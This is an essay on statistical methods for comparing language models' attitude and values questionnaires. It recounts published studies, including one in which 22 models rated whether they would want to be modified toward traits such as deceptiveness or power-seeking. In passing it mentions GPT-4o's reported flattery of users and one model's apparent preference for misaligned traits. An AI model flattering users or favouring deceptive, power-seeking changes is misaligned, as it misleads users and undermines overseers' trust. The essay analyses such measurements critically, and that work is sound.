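*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* is one of the few recent studies of models' moral choices with a published power calculation. Its main experiment put nine models into three simulated jobs. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five full paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. Additional runs in which one option was clearly better brought the total to 10,500 per model.

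The study was meant to detect a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between paraphrases, with a reported power of more than 80%. The power calculation is brief, and the result depends on how often a model chooses each option. For a model that splits its choices evenly, recalculating with a chi-square test gives roughly 75% power with all five levels combined and only about 30% at a single level.

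The effects were so large that this hardly matters. At one level of stakes, paraphrasing changed a model's rate of choosing an option by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Far fewer than 100 runs per combination would have been enough to detect shifts this large, and the researchers could have used the remaining runs to test more scenarios.

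For ranking the models, the sample size is three scenarios, even though the study included 10,500 runs. On the overall competence score, which runs from 0 to 1, Kimi K2.6 scored highest at 0.75 and GPT-5.4 lowest at 0.53. The gaps between them in the three scenarios were 0.28, 0.39 and 0.00. If the scenarios are treated as a sample of possible ones, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so even the first and last places are uncertain. The researchers rightly say that they are demonstrating a method and do not aim to rank models.

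### Comparing many models

A study of 22 models contains 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs. If no two models truly differ and every pair gets a valid test at the 5% level, about 12 pairs will be significant by chance on average. The chance of at least one significant pair is about 94%.

The most and least cautious models are the worst pair to compare, because the gap between their scores could come entirely from noise. If all 22 models had the same true score and each took the original questionnaire, with an independent error of 0.29 (0.41 / √2) in its score, the highest and lowest scores would still be about 1.1 points apart on average.

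There are several standard corrections:

- *Bonferroni* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 231 pairs needs a P value below 0.0002.
- *Holm* applies that limit to the smallest P value, divides by 230 for the next and by 229 for the one after, and stops at the first failure. It protects against any false positive just as well and finds at least as many real differences.
- *Benjamini-Hochberg* limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It is less strict, and suits a study that is looking for pairs to follow up.

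Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction to the published scores of nine models, which make 36 pairs, on the knowledge test MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three would have been significant without the correction, according to a recalculation from the published scores. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so even a very large test may not separate close neighbours. Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers because only total scores were public, and a paired analysis might have separated more neighbours.

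Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. With a Bonferroni correction for 231 pairs, the minimum detectable difference rises from 2.8 to about 4.5 standard errors, or from 1.15 to 1.9 points in the original design. A researcher mainly interested in A and B can avoid this by naming that one comparison beforehand. Correction also does not fix a standard error that is too small. If the researcher pooled the 60 answers from each model, about 88 of the 231 pairs would be significant even if there were no true differences.

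*Partial pooling* tackles the exaggeration directly. It pulls each model's score towards the average of all the models, and pulls harder when the scores are noisy:

share of the gap kept = V_models / (V_models + SE²)

V_models is the variance of the models' true scores, and SE is the standard error of one model's score. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the share would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.084) ≈ 0.32. An observed gap of 1.0 would shrink to 0.32, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

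The result depends on V_models, which the researcher has to estimate from the same scores or from earlier studies. There is some basis for an estimate with 22 models, but almost none with two. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of the same technique in commercial experiments, warns that a badly calibrated prior can leave most of the exaggeration in place or add to it.

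### Choosing a set-up after seeing the results

Researchers also make unreported comparisons when they try several prompts or models and keep one. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can matter in text annotation, where a researcher has a model label texts and then tests a hypothesis on the labels, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, and treated the conclusions from human labels as correct.

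With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong when hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels were weighted equally. For GPT-4o, 26% of the tests without a difference produced a false positive. Where there was a difference, 32% of the tests missed it and another 4% found a significant one in the opposite direction. Errors were most common when the P value was close to 0.05.

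Deliberately choosing the model and prompt could distort results much more. At least one combination gave a significant result in the wrong direction for 68% of the true differences, and a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses without a difference. These percentages measure how often manipulation was possible, not how often an ordinary study goes wrong. The 18 models included some very weak ones, but with only the seven best, false positives were still possible for 70% of the hypotheses.

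Baumann and colleagues did not study attitude questionnaires, so their percentages do not apply here. Someone comparing A with B cannot swap in another model to get a better result, but can still choose the wording, the statements, the temperature and how to treat refusals.

One of these choices alone could produce the invented result. Suppose the true gap is zero and the researcher runs the 12 statements in five wordings, with five repeats each. The measured gap would vary between wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the largest of five such values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. Publishing only the wording that makes A look most cautious would therefore add about 0.37 to A's lead, nearly the whole 0.4. Averaging the five wordings or choosing one in advance would avoid this bias.

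### "Not significant" does not mean "the same"

With a standard error of 0.41, the gap of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.2, which supports neither the conclusion that the models "do not differ" nor the conclusion that A is more cautious.

Evidence that two models are similar calls for an *equivalence test*. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, and both have to succeed:

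(gap + margin) / standard error > 1.645

(gap − margin) / standard error < −1.645

The first test rules out that B leads by the margin or more, and the second rules out that A does. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose half a point is the smallest gap that matters. For the original study, the first test gives (0.4 + 0.5) / 0.41 ≈ 2.2 and succeeds. The second gives (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.41 ≈ −0.2 and fails. The study was too small to show either a difference or equivalence. Even an observed gap of zero would not have established equivalence, because 0.5 / 0.41 is only about 1.2. With this standard error, no result could establish equivalence within a margin smaller than about 0.67 points.

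Now suppose the researcher runs 80 questions in 8 wordings, with a standard error of 0.14, and observes a gap of 0.1. The test statistics are about 4.3 and −2.9, so both tests succeed. The 90% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, and the researcher can report that any difference is smaller than half a point. If the true gap is zero, this design has about a 95% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

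A gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With a standard error of 0.05, a gap of 0.2 is four standard errors from zero, which is evidence that there is a difference. Its 90% interval of 0.12 to 0.28 is also well inside the margin, which is evidence that the difference is too small to matter.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes more data than researchers may expect. Yang uses the same pair of tests to check whether models and people show the same effect. In an example about political attitudes, with 123 model answers and 100 human answers per condition, Yang reports equivalence within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a P value below 0.01. But the variances in the example imply a standard error of about 0.039. Even if the two estimates had agreed perfectly, each test statistic would have been only about 0.5, and the P value about 0.3.

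## Published comparisons re-examined

Three published comparisons of models' attitudes give enough detail for a recount. One collected a single answer to each question, another five, and the third ten.

### Five systems and 40 philosophical questions

*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* is a post on the online forum LessWrong. Its author put 40 questions from the survey, which was given to professional philosophers, to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. Each model got the same prompt, which asked how it would answer "if you had opinions". Each answered every question once.

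The author listed five observations rather than calculating an attitude score. All five systems accepted moral realism (there are objective moral truths), physicalism (the mind is physical) and compatibilism (free will can coexist with determinism). All would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. All except Gemini would take one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

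The author called this a small experiment and published every answer, so readers can count the agreements themselves. The five systems took the same basic position on 24 of the 40 questions, if "leaning towards egalitarianism" counts as egalitarianism and Claude's "agnostic atheism" counts as atheism. If each system had picked at random between two positions, all five would have matched on only two or three questions on average, so chance doesn't explain the agreement, at least for this prompt.

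It recurred in a later test. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave the PhilPapers survey to various models and found that they often agree with each other where philosophers disagree.

The seven questions on which one system took the opposite position to the other four are much weaker evidence. Only Gemini took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and only GPT-4o was willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. If the five systems were identical and each gave its usual answer 95% of the time, a single dissenter would still appear on about 20% of the questions, or 8 out of 40. A rerun could therefore easily produce a different two-boxer, or none. The systems may still differ, and some splits, such as those over eating meat, involved more than one dissenter.

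The 95% figure may be too high. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about responsibility in healthcare, ten times per condition. The median model gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. However, those models chose from five or seven graded options and could easily slip to a neighbouring one, so their answers may vary more than choices between one box and two.

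The 40 answers from one system are not 40 independent observations either. GPT-4o's reply to the trolley question begins "Again, minimizing harm", which suggests that its earlier answer about the footbridge was still in its context. An early answer could have influenced several later ones.

The use of a single prompt is a limitation even for the unanimous answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test of how stable survey answers are when the prompt changes, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.96 across three rewordings, but it fell to 0.88 when the prompt no longer asked the model to pretend and to 0.82 when it asked the model to answer as a language model. GPT-5.4's answers were less stable, with corresponding kappas of 0.80, 0.57 and 0.55. The phrase "If you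 had opinions" also invites a model to pretend, so all five systems might have answered some questions differently without it.

The author also noted that DeepSeek chose to divert the trolley despite endorsing deontology, the view that duties and rules matter more than consequences. Many deontologists would divert it too, but DeepSeek gave a consequentialist reason. One reply is not enough to tell whether this tension is typical of the model or whether DeepSeek would have named another ethical theory on the next run.

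### Twenty-two models and 173 traits

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, another LessWrong post, describes a larger study of 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The study tested whether models would want to stay aligned, meaning safe and well-intentioned, if someone offered to change them. Models rated how much they would want to be modified to have "more" or "less" of a trait, such as honesty, deceptiveness or intelligence, from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 5 ("strongly want"). Each model rated every change five times. With 173 traits and two directions, that makes 1,730 ratings per model, or about 1,700 after refusals.

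The author gave every trait an alignment score from −2 to +2, with honest at +2 and deceptive at −2, and reversed the sign for "less" questions. A model's attitude score is the correlation between its answers and these scores. It is close to 1 if the model answers in favor of the changes the author considers aligned and against the others, and 0 if its answers are unrelated to the alignment scores.

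Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.723 and Grok 4.1 scored 0.037. The author concluded that alignment is something companies train for, and that models probably don't reach it on their own.

The post's confidence intervals use the standard method for correlations. It converts each correlation r to a scale on which the standard error depends only on the number of independent observations, n:

converted r = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

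standard error = 1 / √(n − 3)

The published analysis used an n of about 1,700, which treats repeats as independent. According to a footnote, this is a simplification because the true unit is the combination of trait and direction, but it doesn't change the conclusions qualitatively. There are 346 such combinations, and even that may be too many. A model that answers in favor of becoming more honest will usually answer against becoming less honest, so the second answer adds little information. If each trait counts once, n is 173.

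The published 95% interval for Grok 4.1's correlation is −0.01 to 0.08. It widens to about −0.07 to 0.14 with 346 observations, and to −0.11 to 0.19 with 173. The correlation is still not significantly different from zero, but calling it "essentially zero" is too precise, because the data would also fit a weak preference for or against aligned traits.

Comparisons between models change more. The table gives z, the gap in units of its standard error, for seven comparisons:

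| Comparison | Correlations | z with 1,700 answers | z with 346 combinations | z with 173 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 | 0.723, 0.037 | 25.5 | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 | 0.733, 0.579 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 | 0.266, 0.037 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 0.723, 0.615 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0.693, 0.579 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
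| Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning | 0.193, 0.037 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.733, 0.723 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Anthropic's models score clearly higher than the Grok models on this measure. The lowest-scoring Anthropic model, Opus 4.1, is 3.3 standard errors above the highest-scoring Grok model when each trait counts once.

The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is much less certain. The author describes it as an 18% rise, which looks highly significant with 1,700 observations but isn't significant with 173. The author also credits Anthropic with deliberately moving its flagship model towards alignment, but the questionnaire can't show what Anthropic intended.

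The evidence given for a "regression" at OpenAI is the gap between GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. The gap remains after the recount, but it is between a small model from one generation and the flagship of the next. The closer comparison, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, is as uncertain as the one between the two Claude models. GPT-5-Mini also had the highest score of all 22 models, probably partly by chance. With 346 observations, its lead over GPT-5.1 has a P value of about 0.0003, slightly above the Bonferroni limit for all 231 possible pairs.

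The post's P values for three of these comparisons (0.78, 0.002 and 0.038) match a calculation with 346 observations, not 1,700. The author appears to have counted the repeats as independent only in the intervals and in the test of Grok 4.1 against zero. The main conclusion therefore stands, as the footnote states, but some of the smaller claims depend on what counts as one observation.

These recounts are all approximate. They treat the two models' correlations as independent, although both models rated the same traits. If the models tend to react alike to a trait, a paired analysis would estimate the gap more precisely and raise z. But the list includes the near-synonyms dishonest, deceptive, duplicitous and insincere, so even 173 may overstate the number of independent traits.

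Resampling whole traits would settle most of this. An analyst would draw 173 traits at random with replacement, keep all the answers from both models for each trait drawn, and calculate the difference between the two correlations. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences would form the interval. This would account for the repeats, the two directions and the pairing, as well as the near-synonyms if the analyst grouped them first. The data and code are public, so anyone can do this.

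A second table in the post shows that the order of models with similar scores can easily change. It uses the average of the five repeats to calculate the correlations. Averaging reduces the random variation that weakens a correlation, so most scores rose, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.648 to 0.736 and moved from sixth place to third, although its answers were the same. The rise from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 barely changed, with a z of 2.7 for 346 combinations and 1.9 for 173 traits.

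Averaging also rules out noise as an explanation for Grok 4.1's low score. The model sometimes rated the same trait both 1 and 5, which could have hidden a real preference. But its correlation rose only to 0.044 in the averaged data, where it appears as Grok 4.1 Fast.

The author also makes a stronger claim, that Grok 4.1 "actively prefers misaligned traits". This rests on a partial correlation, which removes the effect of how pleasant each word sounds to people. For Grok 4.1 it is −0.293, with an interval from about −0.42 to −0.15, so the correlation is clearly negative even with only 173 observations. Its meaning, however, depends on how the traits were scored. The author gave positive alignment scores to obedient, docile and submissive, and negative ones to independent and autonomous. Removing the effect of pleasantness gives traits like these more influence on the result, because the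 less pleasant words have the higher alignment scores. A model that would rather be independent than docile would therefore look misaligned. The author acknowledges that this definition is controversial.

The post lists other limits, including refusals and the possibility that models give the answers their training rewarded. GPT-4o's answers are the clearest reason for caution, because they opposed the model becoming more manipulative or sycophantic even though critics widely accused it of flattering its users.

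The broadest agreement in the study is that all 22 models opposed about 25 harmful changes, such as becoming more deceptive, hostile or power-seeking. These changes were selected because every model opposed them, so a few borderline ones might drop out in a rerun. But chance is very unlikely to explain why all 22 models rejected "more deceptive".

Even a statistically reliable gap between models doesn't establish what caused it. One commenter argued that xAI had deliberately trained Grok away from a friendly state it would otherwise have reached. The author replied that such a state can't be very strong if a company can train a model out of it. More questions or repeated runs would not resolve this disagreement.

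### Eight models, ten times each

For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen gave eight models from six companies two questionnaires. The first is a psychological inventory of 18 statements about the world, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring". The models chose one of six answers to each statement, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 5 and combined the scores into scales called Good, Safe, Enticing and Alive. The second has 42 multiple-choice questions about topics such as human nature, morality and knowledge, with 119 possible positions in total.

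Each model completed each questionnaire ten times, with every question in a separate call. For the inventory, the researchers set the temperature to 0.7, except for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which don't accept a temperature setting. For the worldview questions, they used the providers' defaults and shuffled the options on every call. Shuffling makes a preference for the first option visible as variation between repeats. The inventory always listed its six answers in the same order, so any preference for a position could affect the scores without being detected.

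The main finding is that models, on average, described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 adults did, although Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on three of the four scales. The four results are not independent, because the Good scale reuses all the Safe and Enticing statements and two of the Alive ones.

The error bars in the chart of individual models extend one standard deviation either way across the ten runs. They reflect variation from random token sampling and anything else that changes from run to run, but not from the choice of statements, the wording of the statements and instructions, or the fixed order of the answers.

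With ten runs, these bars are about three times (√10) as long as a standard error for these 18 statements. But they may be far too short for a claim about a model's outlook in general. The Alive scale, for example, has only five statements. If we assume that the gap between two models varies from statement to statement with a standard deviation of 1 point, close to the 1.13 in the invented study, the choice of statements alone would give the average gap a standard error of 0.45.

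The researchers paraphrased all 18 statements and ran the inventory ten more times on every model, a check on wording that few studies of this kind make. The 32 new scale averages (eight models on four scales) correlated at 0.99 with the originals and differed from them by 0.15 points on average. The researchers conclude that the scores don't depend on the exact published wording.

That is convincing for the overall picture, but less so for comparing two models. Part of the 0.99 comes from differences between the scales, since every model scored highest on Enticing. If paraphrasing moved each model's score independently by 0.15 points, the gap between two models would change by about 0.21 on average, so models closer together than that could easily swap places. The paraphrases were also close to the originals, with "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place" becoming, for example, "Taken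 overall, the world is a dangerous place". Only one version of the instructions and answer options was used, so the check covers only part of the possible wording noise.

On the worldview questions, two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time, and single runs of two different models did so 22% of the time. On 42 questions, that is about five differences between runs of the same model and nine between models. Running the same model twice would therefore produce more than half as many differences as running two models once each. The comparison of philosophical views had only one questionnaire per model. With ten runs, Lopez-Sola and colleagues could separate the two kinds of difference and show that every model's answers differed less often between its own runs than from other models' answers.

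Of the 119 positions, 53 were unanimous, meaning that every model chose the position in every run or no model ever did. This is strong evidence of agreement, but counting positions makes the agreement look broader than it is, because a three-option question adds three unanimous positions if every model always picks the same option.

The disagreements need more caution. For instance, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism. Both are Chinese, but two models are too few to support a claim about Chinese models in general. Of the 42 topics, collectivism was among the five with the most disagreement, so the gap between models is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers paraphrased only the inventory, so the collectivism result depends on one wording of the question.

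Other claims in the study depend on what counts as one observation:

- *Training.* The abstract suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes models' outlook bleaker. The evidence is one pair of models, Llama 3.1 70B before and after that stage. The earlier version scored significantly higher on three of the four scales, but the researchers ran it 20 times and the later one 10 times, which shows only that these two models differ on these statements. They also had to present the questions to the earlier model as a plain transcript, so the format changed along with the training. The discussion is more cautious than the abstract and calls for tests on other model families.
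- *Conversation.* Six models each held five long conversations with a copy of themselves, and their inventory scores rose afterwards. The significance test treats the 30 conversations as the units. That suits a claim about these six models, but for a claim about models in general there are only six units. Even if all six moved the same way, the smallest possible P value from this kind of test would be 2/64, or about 0.03, before any correction for testing four scales.
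- *Safety.* In an exploratory analysis, models that moved towards moral relativism also tended to give more safe responses, with a correlation of 0.66. This was the largest of 39 such correlations, and the researchers say that their P values don't account for the selection. It is a reason for another study, not yet a finding.

The eight models also share training data and methods, so they are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence about future models than agreement among eight unrelated models would be. The researchers acknowledge this, and therefore mostly report how many models agree and how each one changes instead of treating the eight as a random sample.

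### Comparisons with the World Values Survey

The Economist ran a comparison with more models in June 2026, giving the World Values Survey to 25 leading models, as *Worldviews in Large Language Models* mentions. It reported in its headline that their values are "very different from most people's". This claim is about what the models have in common, so it doesn't depend on how they rank. A ranking would be much harder to defend, because 25 models make 300 pairs to compare.

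A claim about how far models' attitudes are from people's needs other checks, starting with the sampling method. On the same survey, just switching from greedy to sampled answers brought one of Libovický's models back into the human range. He treats each conversation as comparable to one human respondent, so he can compare a model's spread of answers with a population's, but a thousand conversations still describe one model's answers to one set of questions.

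The second check is the survey's language. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 questions from the survey to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. An English-only survey can still support a claim about how models answer in English, but if this result holds for other models, changing the language could affect the answers more than changing the model.

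### Which kinds of claim hold up

Large gaps between models hold up best. In the 22-model survey, the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 would need about 13 independent traits to reach significance. The difference between the two Claude Opus versions would need about 200, and the one between GPT-5-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5 about 17,000. The survey had 173 traits, and under any reasonable count of how many were independent, the first difference is significant and the last is not.

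Rankings of models with similar scores are the least reliable, because a new wording, another set of questions or a different way of averaging the same answers can reorder them. Changes between successive models from one company are also unreliable when the models are alike. The drop from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 stayed significant in every count, though only barely in the strictest. Opus 4.5 may well really score higher than Opus 4.1 on these 173 traits in this wording, but the evidence for a general improvement is weak.

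Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain a shared direction, because it would rarely push every model the same way. But errors common to all the models affect shared directions more than they affect gaps between models. A prompt that raises every model's score equally leaves the gaps unchanged but still biases a claim about all the models. The models fell furthest below people on the Alive scale, which includes the statement that events often seem to happen for the respondent's benefit. A chatbot might disagree because it has no life for events to benefit, whatever its view of the world. If so, adding more runs or more models would not correct the error.

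## What to report

Readers can count the answers in the PhilPapers and 22-model studies again because the answers and the counting methods are public. Most papers about language models give readers less to check.

### Current practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that many comparisons therefore lack the analysis that a strong claim needs, though the differences in the other 84% are not necessarily all noise.

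The 16% figure is approximate and covers only one kind of paper. The review left out company reports and blog posts, where many comparisons of models' attitudes appear, and alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample. A single expert coded most of the papers. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

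AI companies have begun to put error bars on their charts, but readers often can't tell what the bars show. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) gives several examples, which Arawjo happened to see rather than gathered in a survey. Scale AI puts an unlabelled "±" after its scores, and its full leaderboard calls the figure only a "range". Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in just two views of its data. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could refer to a standard error or to a confidence interval of any level. The only clearly labelled 95% intervals that Arawjo found came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

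Error bars need labels because the same data can produce bars of very different lengths. In the invented study, a bar for the gap between A and B would extend about 0.1 points each way if it showed one standard error for these 12 statements as worded, and about 0.8 points each way if it showed a 95% interval for similar statements in similar wordings. Anthropic's phrase may mean it resampled the repeated answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, its bars, like the shorter bar above, leave out the noise from the choice of problems.

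### Existing guidance and software

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score and reporting the number of questions and, where questions come in groups, the number of clusters. A second table should give the gap between two models, its paired standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the models' scores. In Miller's fictional example, a model called Galleon leads one called Dreadnought by 2.5 percentage points on one of three tests, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Without the intervals, Dreadnought would look better overall because it leads on the other two tests, but the intervals for those two gaps include zero.

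The US government's guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public version in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST had listed no final version by early December. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested. It also cautions that automated benchmarks are less effective for subjective evaluations. In NIST AI 800-3, a separate report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their analysis.

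Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's acknowledgment that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format, even though changing the format can shift the results. The Princeton researchers ask NIST to go further and have evaluators run every task several times, reword the instructions and report how much the results change. They also support the draft's suggestions to publish full transcripts and results for each item.

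Software can do much of the arithmetic. *evalci*, a free Python library by Chandrahas, reads a table of scores with a row for each answer and calculates paired tests, intervals and corrections for multiple comparisons. With 12 questions or fewer, its permutation test is exact, meaning that it tries every combination of signs for the gaps and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The 12 gaps in the invented study have 4,096 combinations and give a P value of 0.26, close to the 0.25 from the t test. The researcher has to average the repeats first, or the test will treat all 60 answers as separate questions.

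All of these tools are designed mainly for questions with right and wrong answers. Ten governments' evaluation bodies developed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) as a companion to the NIST draft. *Best Practice* excludes the interpretation of results and "propensity evaluations", which test how likely a model is to respond in a certain way.

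That leaves several gaps for attitude questions. No number on an agree-disagree scale stands for a refusal, which can reasonably score zero on a mathematics test. The researcher also has to decide which answers count as cautious. Neither Miller's formulas nor *evalci* has a term for wording noise. And readers have no ready sense of how much 0.4 points of caution is, whereas a percentage point of accuracy means one more correct answer in a hundred.

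### Describing the size of a gap

An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, not whether it is distinguishable from zero. The simplest one here is the difference in scale points. A gap of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a tenth of the scale's range. It would close if two in every five of Model B's answers were one point higher.

The full distribution of answers shows where such a gap comes from. Suppose the 60 answers from each model were as follows (these counts are invented too):

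| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 18 | 3.9 |
| Model B | 2 | 7 | 18 | 25 | 8 | 3.5 |

The models chose "agree" almost equally often. Most of the gap comes from A's ten extra "strongly agree" answers and B's eight extra neutral ones, so it may partly reflect each model's tendency to choose the end of the scale. The averages alone would not show this. Readers who doubt that the steps on the scale are equal can also recalculate the gap from these counts, using their own numerical values for the answers.

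A third effect size is the probability that one model's answer is higher than the other's:

probability of a higher answer = share of pairs in which A is higher + half the share of ties

The 60 answers from each model form 3,600 pairs. A's answer is higher in 48% of them, B's is higher in 24%, and 28% are ties. Counting each tie as half, the probability that A's answer is higher is 62%. A value of 50% would mean that neither model tends to answer higher. The calculation uses only the order of the options, so it doesn't assume equal steps between them. But most of these pairs match answers to different statements, such as A on deleting files with B on medical advice. In a paired comparison, the researcher should calculate the probability for each statement separately and average the 12 results. The researcher should also resample the statements to get the interval, since the 3,600 pairs are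 far from independent.

The probability that A gives the higher answer, counting ties as half, depends on the temperature. If A answers 4 to a statement with probability 0.55 at temperature 1, B does so with probability 0.45, and both otherwise answer 2, this probability is 55%. It rises to 60% at temperature 0.5 and 100% at temperature 0.

### The trouble with Cohen's d

Many researchers report *Cohen's d*, which divides the gap by a standard deviation:

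d = gap / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a survey of people, the standard deviation usually measures how much people differ from one another, so d compares the difference between two groups with the variation within them. When the data are repeated answers from one model, the standard deviation measures only the randomness of sampling.

Suppose two other invented models complete a questionnaire many times. Their scores average 3.6 and 3.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. Then d is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, far above the threshold for "large", although the gap is only a twentieth of the scale. Without any change in the averages, d rises to 4 if a lower temperature halves the spread, and becomes infinite if each model gives the same answers on every run. A longer questionnaire also inflates d, because averaging over four times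 as many similar statements halves the variation between runs.

Such a d does measure how easily someone could tell the two models apart from a single completed questionnaire each. It can be large even when the gap between the models is tiny, if both answer very consistently.

In the study of models A and B, a researcher could choose among at least five standard deviations:

| Divide the gap of 0.4 by the spread of | Standard deviation | d |
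|---|---|---|
| One model's whole-questionnaire score from run to run | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| One model's repeated answers to one statement | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| One model's averages for the 12 statements | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| All 60 answers from one model | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| The 12 gaps between the models | 1.13 | 0.35 |

A reported d therefore means very little unless its denominator is named. The last version is useful for planning, because the number of questions needed for 80% power in one wording is about 7.85 / d², or 63 statements with five repeats each. It is a poor measure of how far apart the models are, because it falls when they disagree strongly in both directions.

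Most comparisons don't need a standardized effect size. Both models answered the same statements on the same scale, so the gap can be reported in scale points. Standardizing is useful for combining questionnaires with different scales. Reporting the gap as a percentage of the scale's range, here 10%, avoids dividing by any measure of noise.

The alternative is to divide the gap between two models by the standard deviation of attitude scores in a named reference group, either a broad set of models or people who took the same questionnaire. If the true scores of 22 models had a standard deviation of 0.2, a true gap of 0.4 would give a d of 2, which is a large difference for language models. The researcher has to remove the noise from the reference scores before dividing. If each model's score had a standard error of 0.29, the observed standard deviation would be about 0.35, and d would be 1.1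 instead of 2.

### A reporting list

The third column of this table lists the minimum to report for a one-day study. The last column lists what a published paper should add.

| Report | Reason | One-day study | Publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Providers update and withdraw models | Exact version name, dates of the calls | The provider, if several host the model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions can change every answer | Full text, or "none" | Any tools, memory or earlier conversation |
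| Temperature and reasoning setting | Both can move averages as well as spread, and some models ignore the temperature | Values, or "provider's default" | Results at a second setting |
| Wordings | A new wording can reverse a gap | Full text of each, with answer options and their order | The gap in each wording |
| Counts | 60 answers to 12 questions are not 60 questions | Questions, wordings and repeats, separately | Number of themes or other clusters |
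| Refusals | Their coding can create a gap | Number per model and the rule used | The gap under other rules |
| Scoring rule | Readers need to know what a high score means | Code for each answer, reversed statements | Full answer distributions |
| Unit of analysis | Counting repeats as independent shrinks the error | One phrase, such as "gaps on 12 questions" | Analysis code |
| Interval | Its width depends on the noise it includes | 95% interval and the sources it leaves out | Estimated variance components |
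| Number of comparisons | The largest of many gaps is probably exaggerated | All models, prompts and scores tried, including those dropped | Correction method |
| Minimum detectable difference | It separates "no difference" from "too small to tell" | 2.8 × the standard error | The calculation made before collecting data |
| Raw answers | Others can recount them | A file with one row per answer | Transcripts, with refusals and any visible reasoning |

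A one-day study can't be expected to pilot several wordings, but its report should at least include the note "this interval leaves out the effect of wording" next to the interval.

Sharing the raw data file probably gives readers the most information for the least work. If the file has columns for the model, question, wording, repeat and answer, a reader can recover the counts, recode the refusals and choose another unit of analysis. The researcher has to report separately which prompts they tried and dropped, because the file won't show them.

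The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions private lowers the risk that models train on them. A researcher who plans to reuse a questionnaire for years could therefore publish all the answers but only some of the statements. For a single study, the risk of publishing every statement is small compared with the benefit of letting readers judge them.

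### A model results paragraph

For the study of models A and B, a results paragraph could read as follows. As before, all the details are invented.

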